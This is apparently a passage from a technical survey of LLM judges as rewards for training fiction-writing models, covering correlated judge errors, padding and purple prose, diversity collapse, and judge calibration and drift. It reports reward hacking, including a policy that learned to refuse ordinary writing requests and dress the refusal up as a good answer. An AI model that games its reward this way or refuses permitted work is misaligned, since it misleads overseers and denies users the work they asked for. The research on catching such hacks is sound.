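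That precaution may achieve less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pairs of responses in which the better one was known. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the formula that Shen and colleagues use for overlapping criteria, three such judges are worth

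$$\frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.56} \approx 1.4$$

independent ones. Across the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as strongly correlated between developers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

Other studies also find shared errors, though their findings differ on the role of the developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that in rubric scoring, even two different kinds of judge from different companies tend to err in the same places.

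When three reference judges all reject a criterion, their verdicts aren't three independent confirmations. If the judges share a mistake with the training judge, the policy can exploit it without raising the exploitation rate. Shared mistakes may be especially likely in fiction, where the judges could share a taste that readers don't have.

Weaker models can help because their errors differ from those of stronger ones. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On general requests, however, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%). On a set of safety questions, the mixed group did better (71.3% against 68.0%). A weak judge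 whose errors are unrelated to a stronger judge's may be most useful for flagging stories that a person should read.

### Stopping early

Since reward hacking tends to grow over a run, a developer can save versions of the policy during training and keep the one from just before the decline. In the dropout experiments, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the full science rubrics peaked at 67.5%, about ten points above the late average with 50% dropout. Combining dropout with this method gave a peak of 69.8%. Dropout therefore adds little for a developer who can find the peak, and is more useful when nobody is checking or when the peak is hard to locate.

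Finding the peak requires a measure other than the training reward, such as a reference judge or the probability signal. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses outside quality tests to decide automatically when to stop a run, and is meant for companies that train many models on shared hardware. In a simulation, 98% of the runs it flagged involved reward hacking, and it caught 99% of the runs that did. The simulated runs used learned reward models, so the result is weak evidence about judges with rubrics.

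Early stopping keeps what the policy has learned but can't make up for a poor judge. On HealthBench, the medical run trained with the weak judge gained 0.078 at its best point, while the run trained with the strong judge gained 0.105. The gap was much larger for Ye and Benton's short stories, where early stopping kept only 8% of the possible improvement.

The result also depends on what the outside measure covers. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score gave no reason to stop before step 350, yet the judges without a rubric rated the final model a point below the untrained one. For stories, a developer could have readers who haven't seen the rubric compare stories from each saved version with stories from the untrained model.

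## What exploited rewards do to the writing

Two stories can get identical verdicts from a judge and still read very differently. The two invented passages below are short responses to the ghost-story request. Both have a first-person narrator, a haunting that drives the events, a specific setting and an ending that depends on an earlier detail.

> In the hush of early morning, I came to the ancient lighthouse at Carrow Point, where a lantern glowed by the door like a forgotten promise. That night, wet footprints crept up the winding stairs. An ineffable dread filled my heart, and a nameless terror took hold of my soul. I seized the lantern and fled to the top, but the ghost pursued me, relentless as the sea. With trembling hands I raised the lantern high. Its radiance pierced the darkness, and the ghost was gone. Some lights, I realized, are never meant to go out.

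> The last keeper of the lighthouse at Carrow Point had left me one instruction, to put out the lantern by the door before I went up to bed. The first night I forgot, and in the morning there were wet footprints from the door to the foot of the stairs. The second night I remembered, and they went up as far as the fourth step. On the third night I left it burning and sat down beside it to wait. Towards two o'clock, someone on the stairs behind me leaned over my shoulder and blew it out.

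The first passage opens with a stock phrase, states the narrator's fear twice in different words and ends with a moral. In the second, the footprints go further when the lantern is out, so the reader can work out that the old keeper's instruction was bad advice. None of the four criteria covers that, and a criterion that did would apply to hardly any other ghost story.

If the policy writes the first kind of story far more often than the second, GRPO will mostly reinforce the first kind.

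### Stock openings, padding and impressive words

Wu and colleagues saw three such habits in LongWriter-Zero, which they trained with separate rewards for length, writing quality and format. Two came from the reward model for writing quality. It reliably gave good scores to formulaic openings such as "Early morning...", so the policy learned to use them. It also slightly favoured sophisticated-sounding words, so the policy inserted them where they added no meaning.

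The third habit, padding, came from the length reward. The policy repeated passages with slight changes that avoided the penalties for overlapping sentences and repeated word sequences.

In response, the researchers added structural checks and a repetition detector that looks for repeated patterns as well as repeated words. They say this substantially reduced the most common hacks without eliminating them. They don't report how often each hack occurred before or after, and neither addition seems suited to catching stock openings or empty vocabulary.

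A later test suggests that a lot of repetition remained. Rajendhran and colleagues gave LongWriter-Zero 180 story prompts with target lengths from 1,000 to 12,000 words. In a typical output, 58% of the non-empty lines were exact copies of earlier lines. When asked for 2,000 to 3,000 words, the model wrote a median of 10,990, so it was padding stories that were already long enough. It repeated itself much less on two other benchmarks, where its texts averaged about 3,000 words, which may be why earlier tests didn't expose the problem. Rajendhran and colleagues think its poor results were partly due to the prompts differing from those it had trained on.

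One of the samples Wu and colleagues chose to publish is a 400-word first-person ghost story, written to a prompt that required clear logic. In the first paragraph, the narrator remembers being rocked to sleep by their mother, but in the second, the narrator says she died giving birth to them. The rocking chair is first in the living room and later in the nursery. The first three paragraphs contain five similes, including a silence that falls "like a guillotine". A single story can't show which reward, if any, caused these flaws, but most readers would notice the contradiction about the mother.

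### High scores without a story

Unlike LongWriter-Zero, which attempted the task, the policy trained in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scored well on creative writing without writing what the user had asked for.

Researchers wanted to know whether judges that reason before scoring provide better rewards than judges that score immediately. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the reference judge and scored responses from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, some with reasoning and some without. They then used these models as judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO on general chatbot requests.

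The table shows how well the training judges agreed with the reference judge on a fixed set of responses, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The last column describes the reference judge's scores for the policies during training.

| Training judge | Agreement | Reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Eventually fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Eventually fell |
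| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

With every judge, most policies' training scores rose to nearly the maximum of 9. When the judge didn't reason, the reference judge's scores eventually fell, and using a larger judge only delayed the decline. Rubrics written by the reference judge didn't prevent it either. Agreement rates didn't predict the decline, since the 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the reference judge slightly more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did.

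Trained with reasoning judges, the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B learned to refuse ordinary writing requests, invent a justification and add text that presented the refusal as a good answer. Reference scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, by which time the policy was using this strategy. The training seemed successful until the researchers read the outputs. They found the strategy in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions to target it, but the judge still failed to detect it.

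The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. This was just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On the benchmark's other difficult requests, the policy scored only 39.1%. A second policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, used similar tricks and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the other requests.

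This is a serious problem for monitoring that relies on a gap between the training judge's scores and a reference judge's, because both gave high scores to the same misleading text. A person reading a handful of outputs would have noticed the misleading text immediately. The training judges had learned from examples of the reference judge's reasoning, which may have passed on its weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without those examples, the reference scores fell, as they had with the other judges. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, but it comes from the same developer as gpt-oss-120b, so the result doesn't show that the trick would work on every company's models. The policies based on Qwen models also did worse on Arena-Hard.

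### POLARIS: putting the faults in the rubric

Rajendhran and colleagues tried to penalize the symptoms of bad AI fiction directly. Their rubric for long stories awards up to 100 points for six merits and takes off up to 151 for ten faults. The researchers added three of the faults after studying AI-written stories:

- Generic language costs up to 15 points. It covers stock phrases that would fit many unrelated stories.
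- Predictability and cliché cost up to 8 points, depending on how easily an experienced reader could guess what comes next. A familiar genre costs nothing if the story handles it well.
- Overwrought language costs up to 20 points. It covers forced metaphors, sentences that sound literary but mean nothing, and too many comparisons in a row.

The last of these was a response to exploitation, because models trained towards the merits had started to write purple prose. The merits include a distinctive voice and sensory detail, together worth up to 35 points, and ornate writing is an easy way to suggest both.

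Very short stories also scored too well, because they give a judge fewer sentences to fault. The researchers therefore multiplied the reward by the square root of the story's length relative to its target, with a minimum of 0.15. A story a quarter of the requested length keeps half its reward.

The training data were 1,388 published stories by 431 authors, with prompts that a language model had reconstructed from the stories. In each group's update, the weight of the human-written story rose from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps, while the policy's own stories had a weight of 1.

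The table gives scores from GPT-5.4 on the 180 test prompts. EQ-Bench Longform is a separate rubric with 12 criteria.

| Stories by | POLARIS rubric | Same, 8,000–12,000 words | EQ-Bench Longform |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-Zero | −27.1 | −41.2 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 18.5 | −11.8 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, plain GRPO | 49.7 | 37.7 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, POLARIS | 52.1 | 44.1 | 59.8 |
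| GPT-5.4 | 72.4 | 59.5 | 80.3 |
| Human authors | 68.7 | 71.4 | 74.2 |

Plain GRPO with the same rubric reward produced most of the improvement. Adding human stories to the groups raised the score by another 2.4 points, or 6.4 on the longest stories, but each figure comes from a single training run. GPT-5.4 also scored its own stories above those from published anthologies, except at the greatest lengths, so a high score on this rubric doesn't necessarily mean a story is as good as published fiction.

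Two freelance editors and writers rated stories and other texts for 20 prompts without knowing which model had written them. POLARIS won 67.5% of the comparisons with the untrained model, counting ties as half a win, and 51.2% of those with a model three times its size. The study was small, but it gives some evidence that readers noticed the improvement too.

The annotators still complained of heavy, jargon-filled prose and contradictory details. The EQ-Bench scores support the complaint about prose. On a scale where 20 is the worst, the score for purple prose fell only from 15.5 to 14.5, while GPT-5.4 scored 6.8. The score for unsurprising or uncreative writing improved much more, from 8.9 to 4.5. Rajendhran and colleagues suggest that the ornate style may come from the original model and be harder to train away.

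One rated text was a first-person ghost story meant to be extremely scary and logically clear. It opened with the claim that people once measured rooms in square footage and now had to measure them in latency. An automatic judge gave the story full marks for coherence, while the two annotators gave it 3 and 2 out of 5. Their overall ratings were 4 and 1, and the second annotator wrote that it was neither scary nor a ghost story.

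Training a judge specifically for fiction doesn't remove such disagreements. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) started from more than 4,000 pairs of story passages that professional screenwriters had compared. Its best judge agreed with screenwriters on 68% of test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, which still leaves many errors for a policy to exploit.

Heavily penalizing ornate prose can reward dullness. EQ-Bench's standard formula gives forced metaphor five times the normal weight. Rajendhran and colleagues found that under this formula, a version of their model that produced repetitive, incoherent text scored 41.9, above the untrained model (32.2) and close to POLARIS (45.7). The incoherent version avoided the penalty because it hardly used metaphors. With equal weights, its score fell to 26.0, well below the other two. A policy trained on the standard formula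 could learn the same shortcut.

### Stories that resemble one another

A judge that reads one story at a time can recognize a common cliché, but not a pattern the policy repeats across stories. If every ghost story ended with an unseen figure blowing out a lantern, the judge might rate each ending as original, but a user who asked for three stories would notice the repetition.

Rewarding each text separately gives the policy no reason to vary. For one prompt, the average reward is

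$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y)$$

where π(*y*) is the probability that the policy writes story *y* and *R*(*y*) is that story's reward. The sum is highest when all the probability goes to the story with the highest reward. If several stories tie for first place, writing only one of them earns as much as alternating between them.

GRPO can speed up this loss of variety. Suppose that in a group of four stories, two are set in a lighthouse and earn 0.81, while two are set in a hospital and earn 0.80. The advantages are +1 for the lighthouse stories and −1 for the hospital stories, despite the tiny difference in reward. Once the policy writes only lighthouse stories and they all score the same, every advantage is zero, so training doesn't bring the hospital stories back. A penalty for moving away from the original model would slow the loss, but both LongWriter-Zero and POLARIS trained without one.

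*DiverseGRPO* (2025) makes the same argument about image generation, where the results included nearly identical faces. It adds a reward that depends on the whole set of images for a prompt. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) analyzes the problem mathematically and concludes that GRPO and two other common training methods each reduce variety in a different way. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that a measure that scores outputs one at a time can't detect this loss.

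There is good evidence that current models' fiction lacks variety. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models using simple requests such as "Write a story". At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. More than half had a lighthouse, and 26.5% had a character called Elias, a name about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in recent novels.

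Models also repeat themselves in poetry. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1.1 million poems with 16 open models, and every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. One family of models began 16.8% of its poems with "in twilight's hush". Even the weakest model could rhyme nearly 3,800 different words, but the models relied on a small share of their rhymes.

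Evidence that judge rewards cause this sameness is much weaker. Hamilton and Mimno traced the 11 words through the training data of one open model, OLMo 3. They appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for fine-tuning on examples, 8.0% of those used for training on preferences and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. The increase is consistent with later stages mattering more, but even 10.9% is far below 88.3%. The researchers do not identify the cause, but speculate that training may favor stories without adult content or copyrighted characters.

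*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found an especially sharp conflict between quality and variety in creative writing. In one line of models, reinforcement learning restored about 5% of the variety that earlier training stages had removed, mainly in code and summaries. Another model, trained by reinforcement learning without any reward for creative writing, kept almost all its original variety but won only about half its quality comparisons. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always make outputs more alike, and the effect probably depends on what the reward measures.

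Most research on preserving variety during reinforcement learning concerns mathematics, according to *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026). The most direct evidence about stories comes from Ye and Benton, who trained a policy on a judge's scores and observed that its stories became very similar. A proper test would measure variety before and after training on a judge's verdicts, and compare the change with the change under a different reward.

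One remedy is to reward differences within the group. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) does this for genre, style, tone and the names of characters and places. In a group of eight stories with four possible tones, for example, the ideal is two stories in each tone. The method uses standard measures of difference in wording or meaning only for evaluation, because a policy could exploit them as rewards. A policy might also exploit the method's own reward by telling the same story in four tones with new names each time. To check for this, a developer could sample a hundred stories for one prompt from each saved version of the policy and count how many share a plot or a final image.

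## Judges that are too lenient or too strict

A judge's pass line can be wrong before training begins. Suppose readers accept the endings of 40 out of 100 ghost stories, but the judge passes 60. A judge is miscalibrated when it is consistently more lenient or stricter than the human standard its verdicts are meant to represent.

For a binary verdict, two rates describe the mismatch:

- The false-pass rate is the share of texts the judge passes among those that readers would fail.
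- The false-fail rate is the share of texts the judge fails among those that readers would pass.

A lenient judge has a high false-pass rate, and a strict one has a high false-fail rate. A judge that bases its verdicts on the wrong things can have both.

A graded score is miscalibrated if the judge's 7 doesn't mean what people mean by a 7. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a report of about 12,000 tokens on simulating an electric field around a catalyst. The user's problem was the molecule's uncertain orientation, which the report covered in a few sentences. The judge, Qwen3-Max, gave the report 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

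Correlation alone can't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. If a judge gives every story exactly two points more than readers do, its scores still correlate perfectly with theirs. *LLM Review* (2026), a study of creative writing, therefore compares a judge's scores with the average of nine human ratings using absolute agreement, the average difference (with the range that contains 95% of the differences) and correlation.

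If a judge scores every text two points too high or too low, GRPO's training signal doesn't change, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The offset matters if the developer converts the score to a pass or fail, or multiplies it by a length reward. It also matters if the offset varies between kinds of text. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, the model's scores differed significantly from people's on all 11 dimensions. On some dimensions, it gave every AI-written story the same score, even though different models wrote them. The policy would learn nothing from such a dimension under GRPO, because all its stories are AI-written.

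### Noise, bias and disagreement

Random noise makes a judge's verdict change from one reading to the next. Averaging repeated scores reduces this noise but doesn't correct miscalibration. When Chen, Dong and colleagues showed Kimi-K2.6 pairs of creative texts in both orders, it contradicted itself on only 10.6% of the pairs, but it agreed with the experts only 56% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

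Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't help much either, because they make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the votes of Qwen3 judges on an instruction-following test.

Disagreement among readers is a separate problem. If six out of ten readers accept an ending, a yes-or-no verdict will contradict some readers either way, and neither verdict is simply an error.

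Tests outside fiction suggest that leniency is the more common fault. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Wrong passes outnumbered wrong fails three to one, and about two to one for the strongest judges. The most common mistake was to accept an unfinished task. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) calls this tendency "agreeableness bias" and found that ordinary voting among judges doesn't remove it. Essay grading may be an exception. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites earlier work in which language models gave lower marks than people and penalized small errors that people overlooked. Developers therefore have to measure whether a judge is too lenient or too strict for each task.

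### Correcting a pass rate

Wei and colleagues, who trained a small model to write Chinese greetings, published enough figures to calculate their judge's error rates. They tested the judge on 1,000 good greetings and 1,000 poor ones. It passed 97.7% of the good ones (its recall), and 78.5% of the greetings it passed were good (its precision). It passed 977 good greetings, so it passed 977/0.785, or about 1,244, overall. The other 267 or so were poor. The judge therefore passed about 27% of the poor greetings (its false-pass rate) and failed 2.3% of the good ones (its false-fail rate).

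The precision applies only to an even mix of good and poor texts. If only 20% of a policy's greetings were good, the same judge would pass about 195 good ones and 214 poor ones in every thousand, so more than half of its passes would be wrong.

The two error rates allow a developer to correct an observed pass rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from texts that both people and the judge have labeled. If *p* is the observed pass rate, *f* the false-pass rate and *m* the false-fail rate, the true share of good texts is

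$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{1 - f - m}$$

For Wei and colleagues' judge, the correction lowers an observed pass rate of 60% to (0.60 − 0.267)/(1 − 0.267 − 0.023), or about 47%. The uncorrected rate is too high when the true share is below *f*/(*f* + *m*), which is 92% for this judge, and too low when the true share is above it, because false fails then outnumber false passes.

A small labeled sample makes the corrected figure uncertain. If the developer had estimated the false-pass rate from 100 poor texts instead of 1,000, it could plausibly be from 18% to 35%. The corrected pass rate would then lie between about 40% and 53%, even if the other figures were exact.

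The correction also assumes the judge's error rates stay the same, but training can change them by changing the texts. Suppose the share of good ghost-story endings stays at 47%, but the policy learns to repeat a phrase from the opening, which raises the judge's false-pass rate from 27% to 60%. The observed pass rate rises from 60% to 78%. With the old error rates, the corrected estimate of the share of good endings is 72%, so the developer sees a large improvement that didn't happen.

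Wei and colleagues' results show that error rates may not carry over even to the untrained model. The table applies the correction to greetings for common occasions and compares the result with the share that trained human evaluators accepted. All figures are percentages.

| Greetings written by | Judge's pass rate | Corrected | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.8 | 28.3 | 50.0 |
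| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 56.0 | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with the judge | 96.6 | 98.5 | 95.0 |

The correction makes every estimate worse. One reason may be that the 2,000 test greetings came from the internet, where errors can differ from those in model-written text. Another possible reason is that the labels for the test greetings came from how often users clicked on and copied them, whereas the evaluators used a rubric with five qualities.

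False passes and false fails can cancel out in a pass rate, so the close match between the first and last columns doesn't prove that the judge was accurate. Wei and colleagues report only that the judge agreed with people on more than 70% of individual greetings. GRPO depends on the judge's individual verdicts, so errors that cancel in the average still affect training.

### What a misplaced pass line does to training

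Wei and colleagues used a debate between language models to produce their reward model's training data, and they also tested the debate with each side removed in turn. The system rejected almost every greeting without the model that listed strengths, and accepted almost every greeting without the model that listed weaknesses.

All figures in the table are percentages. The first two columns of figures come from the same 2,000 greetings. The last two give the chance that all eight greetings in a group would get the same verdict, and so produce no training signal, if half or 90% of the policy's greetings were good. They assume the same mix of good and bad greetings for every prompt.

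| Judge | Good texts passed | Poor texts passed | No signal, half good | No signal, 90% good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge used as the reward | 97.7 | 26.7 | 2 | 45 |
| Debate, both sides | 87.9 | 12.7 | 1 | 17 |
| Debate, weaknesses only | 7.4 | 0.1 | 74 | 58 |
| Debate, strengths only | 100 | 99.9 | over 99 | over 99 |

The system that was given only weaknesses was almost always right when it passed a greeting (74 times out of 75). But it would give no signal in most groups, and where it did pass one greeting, GRPO would make the other good ones less likely along with the poor ones. About 97% of the greetings failed by the judge used as the reward were poor, so that judge could steer a weak policy away from its worst texts, but it will have fewer texts to fail as the policy improves.

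A judge that gives fewer unanimous verdicts provides more signal, but it isn't always a better judge. If 90% of the greetings were good, a perfect judge would give a unanimous verdict in 43% of groups. The two-sided debate would do so in only 17%, but more than half of the greetings it failed would be good.

A pass line that matches readers' standards can also give a poor training signal. If readers would accept almost none of a small model's endings, an accurate judge fails nearly all of them, which leaves the policy little to learn from. The developer could keep the accurate criterion and add an easier one, such as whether an object from the opening reappears in the last paragraph. The easier criterion needs a small weight because a story can meet it mechanically.

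The same passing score can be too low for one kind of request and suitable for another. Li, Chang and colleagues counted an answer as a success if GPT-4 gave it at least 4 out of 5. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 97% of requests for simple explanations, but on 39% of requests in a dataset built from web documents. If every prompt had its dataset's success rate, all answers in a group of eight would get the same verdict about 76% of the time for simple explanations and 2% of the time for the web-document dataset.

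### How well judges match readers of fiction

Most tests of creative-writing judges have the judge pick the better of two texts. This measures whether the judge ranks texts as people do, but not how good a text must be for the judge to pass it. A judge that picks the better story every time could still be too lenient and pass both.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit forum where users respond to writing prompts. The preferred story in each pair is the one with clearly more upvotes. To make the comparison fairer, it used only pairs in which the winner was posted later and so had less time to gather votes, and it balanced the pairs so that longer stories didn't win more often.

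The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the Reddit users 73% of the time, while the smallest open models agreed 58% to 60% of the time. Reward models trained on another 43,827 pairs reached 78%. Those trained to write out their reasoning first reached only 72%, so written reasoning doesn't guarantee a better verdict on fiction.

Newer results on the same test are mixed. *UniCreative* reported 80.7% in April 2026 for a judge trained to compare two texts. In October, *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported scores from 57% to 70% for six open reward models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The paper's own 12-billion-parameter model also reached 70%, although its training data included stories from *LitBench*.

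A reward model that agrees with Reddit votes may not judge a policy's stories as well. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their trained reward model to select the best and worst. Human readers preferred the top-scored story only 56.4% of the time, and GRPO has to rank stories that usually differ less than these pairs. On four of five other writing benchmarks, the reward model scored between 47% and 54%, close to guessing.

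Judges score lower on tests with expert labels. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) has 1,800 pairs of model-written texts in English and Chinese, which its developers screened for factual errors, bad grammar and large differences in length. Fourteen general-purpose judges averaged 53.9%. One reward model that reasons before choosing reached 81.8% in English, but two related models scored only 57% and 63%, so reasoning alone can't explain its success.

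In June 2026, Chen, Dong and colleagues tested newer judges, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6, on a sample from the same benchmark. Agreement ranged from 51% to 64%. Average agreement was about 58% with or without a rubric, but on one set of research reports, a rubric raised it from 55% to 71%. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

A judge can also choose correctly for bad reasons, because a guess between two texts is right half the time. Li, Wang and colleagues checked this on general requests by comparing their model's explanations with human reviewers' critiques. When they rewarded only correct choices, 26% of the correct choices came with an unreliable explanation. When they also rewarded explanations for covering the points a reviewer would raise, the share fell to 17%.

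### Removing requirements from the prompt

Judges do much better when the task is to check explicit requirements. In April 2026, Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, published a test that creates texts of known order without asking people to rank them:

1. They take a writing request with five requirements on content, style, format or length.
2. DeepSeek-R1 writes one response to the full request, then four more to versions with one, two, three and four requirements removed.
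3. The judge or reward model ranks all five responses against the full request.
4. The expected ranking runs from the response that had every requirement to the one that had only one.

The test covers 550 requests. The table gives the rank correlation with the expected order (100 is perfect) and the percentage of requests for which the whole ranking was right.

| Ranked by | Correlation | Whole ranking right |
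|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model, 8B, based on Llama | 75.4 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 85.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 93.6 | 78.7 |
| Ren and colleagues' reward model, 7B | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Human annotators | 95.7 | 79.4 |

The paper describes its own 7-billion-parameter model as the best on every measure, but the larger judge got slightly more whole rankings right. The human result also suggests that the expected order isn't always correct, because a response can meet a requirement its writer never saw. For example, a ghost story might happen to be in the first person.

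The test seems to predict how useful a scoring model is in training. Ren and colleagues trained the same policy with each of three of the scoring models, and the resulting policies ranked in the same order on WritingBench as their scoring models did on the test. But this is only three runs, and WritingBench itself checks many explicit requirements.

A high score doesn't show that a judge recognizes good writing, since a dull story that meets all five requirements should rank at the top. The test also doesn't show where the judge draws the line between pass and fail. A developer could adapt it by removing one requirement and counting how often the judge still passes that criterion. This would give an easy first estimate of false passes, although people would have to exclude stories that met the requirement by chance.

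### Calibrating the judge

The basic method is to compare the judge's verdicts with people's on the texts it will score. For the ghost stories, a developer might take 200 from the current policy and have readers decide whether each story meets each criterion, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample should include both passes and fails, because a developer who checks only the passes will miss the false fails.

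The developer has to measure the judge's error rate separately for each criterion. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 1% of stories that break the first-person rule, 12% of those with a weak haunting, 15% of those with a vague setting and 40% of those with a poor ending. From the 17% average alone, the developer couldn't tell that the judge's verdicts on endings are unreliable. The developer could rewrite that criterion, reduce its weight or use a stronger judge for it alone.

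If the judge gives a graded score, the developer can also move the passing score. If readers usually reject stories that the judge gives a 7 but accept those it gives an 8, the passing score should be 8. Moving it can balance false passes against false fails, but it can't correct the judge's ranking. If the judge gives a flashy, empty story a 9 and a better, quieter one a 6, no passing score will pass only the better story.

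Examples close to the pass line can show the judge what a criterion means. For the criterion that the ending grows out of an earlier detail, the developer could add two cases to the instructions:

- **Just passes:** The narrator recognizes the ghost by its cough, which came through the bedroom wall in the first paragraph.
- **Just fails:** The narrator finds the key from the first paragraph in a coat pocket, but the ending would be the same without it.

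The choice of examples affects how closely a judge agrees with experts. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared a judge's rankings of systems that write literature reviews with experts' rankings. Without examples, Qwen3-235B's correlation with the experts was between 0.43 and 0.55 on five measures. Random examples gave 0.48 to 0.74, and examples selected for relevance and variety gave 0.58 to 0.84. These are correlations between rankings, so they don't show whether examples also correct a judge that is too lenient or too strict.

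People who label the texts need calibration too. For *Beyond Correctness*, 11 annotators trained for eight hours, which included practising on 50 agreed examples and discussing their disagreements. Their four-point scale described each level. A 2, for instance, was a complete and well-structured text that lacked originality, while a 3 was good enough to publish.

Judge scores need checking against human labels even when the judge agrees closely with people. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that, on rating scales, the risk of falsely finding a difference between two systems was highest at levels of agreement usually called "almost perfect". The paper recommends always correcting the scores with human labels. For the simplest correction, suppose a judge's average over 5,000 stories is 7.4. If readers score a random 200 of those stories 1.6 points lower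 on average than the judge does, the corrected average is 5.8. Collecting new labels on outputs from each saved version of the policy avoids assuming that old error rates still apply.

This correction improves the estimate of average quality but doesn't change the rewards for individual stories. To improve those rewards, the developer has to change the judge, its instructions or its pass line, then test the new version on stories that weren't used as examples.

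### Calibration when readers disagree

A judge's error rates mean little until the developer has chosen whose judgment counts and how much agreement to require. If six out of ten readers accept a story's ending and the judge passes it, the verdict is correct when the standard is a simple majority, but it is a false pass when the standard is eight out of ten.

Disagreement among readers also limits how well a judge can score. If 70% of readers accept each story in a test, a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a randomly chosen reader only 70% of the time. A fair test compares how often the judge agrees with readers to how often readers agree with one another. Reader disagreement explains less of the poor results on *Beyond Correctness*, which kept a pair of texts only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one.

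The judge could estimate what share of readers would accept the ending, rather than give its own verdict. It would be well calibrated if readers accepted the endings it rated at 60% about 60% of the time. The policy would then earn 0.6 for such a divisive ending instead of 0 or 1. However, this reward favors stories that nearly everyone finds acceptable over those that a minority loves.

A judge can also be calibrated to one person. In *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained judges to predict individual experts' answers to the Torrance questions about stories. Their method matched those answers better than ordinary fine-tuning did, and they consider it especially useful where experts disagree. A magazine could calibrate a judge to its own fiction editor, but a policy trained with that judge would also learn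 the editor's dislikes.

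## When the judge's standard shifts

A judge that agrees with readers at the start of training may disagree with them later. Such drift has three sources:

- **The judge model changes.** A provider updates the model, or the developer moves to a newer one.
- **The criteria change.** Someone rewrites "The ending grows out of a detail from earlier in the story" as "The ending clearly refers to an earlier detail", and stories that only repeat a phrase start to pass.
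- **The texts change.** The policy starts to write stories unlike those on which the developer checked the judge.

Every training update changes the texts the policy writes. The judge model and the criteria change only when a person or company changes them, though a provider may change the judge model without the developer noticing.

### What a shift does to each reward

Suppose a judge scores four ghost stories 5, 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, and an updated version of the judge scores each story one point higher. A uniform increase like this doesn't change the advantages calculated from the graded scores. But if the developer converts the scores to verdicts with a pass line at 7, the number of passes rises from two to three.

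| Story | Old score | New score | Graded advantage, old and new | Binary advantage, old | Binary advantage, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | −1.34 | −1 | −1.73 |
| B | 6 | 7 | −0.45 | −1 | +0.58 |
| C | 7 | 8 | +0.45 | +1 | +0.58 |
| D | 8 | 9 | +1.34 | +1 | +0.58 |

With binary verdicts, the update used to make story B less likely, but now it reinforces B as strongly as D. If the judge became more lenient by another point, all four stories would pass and the group would provide no training signal.

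Graded scores are safe only if every story in the group shifts by the same amount. If the provider switches versions while the program is scoring a group, and only A and B get the extra point, B ties with C. Even an equal shift can matter if quality is multiplied by the length reward, because a more lenient judge then gives length more influence. With the clipped linear length reward and a 400-word target, a 400-word story with a score of 6 ties with a 300-word story with a score of 8, since 6 × 1 = 8 × 0.75. If both scores rise by one point, the 400-word story leads 7 to 6.75.

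The average score in the training log jumps by a point even when the advantages stay the same, and a developer could mistake the jump for better writing.

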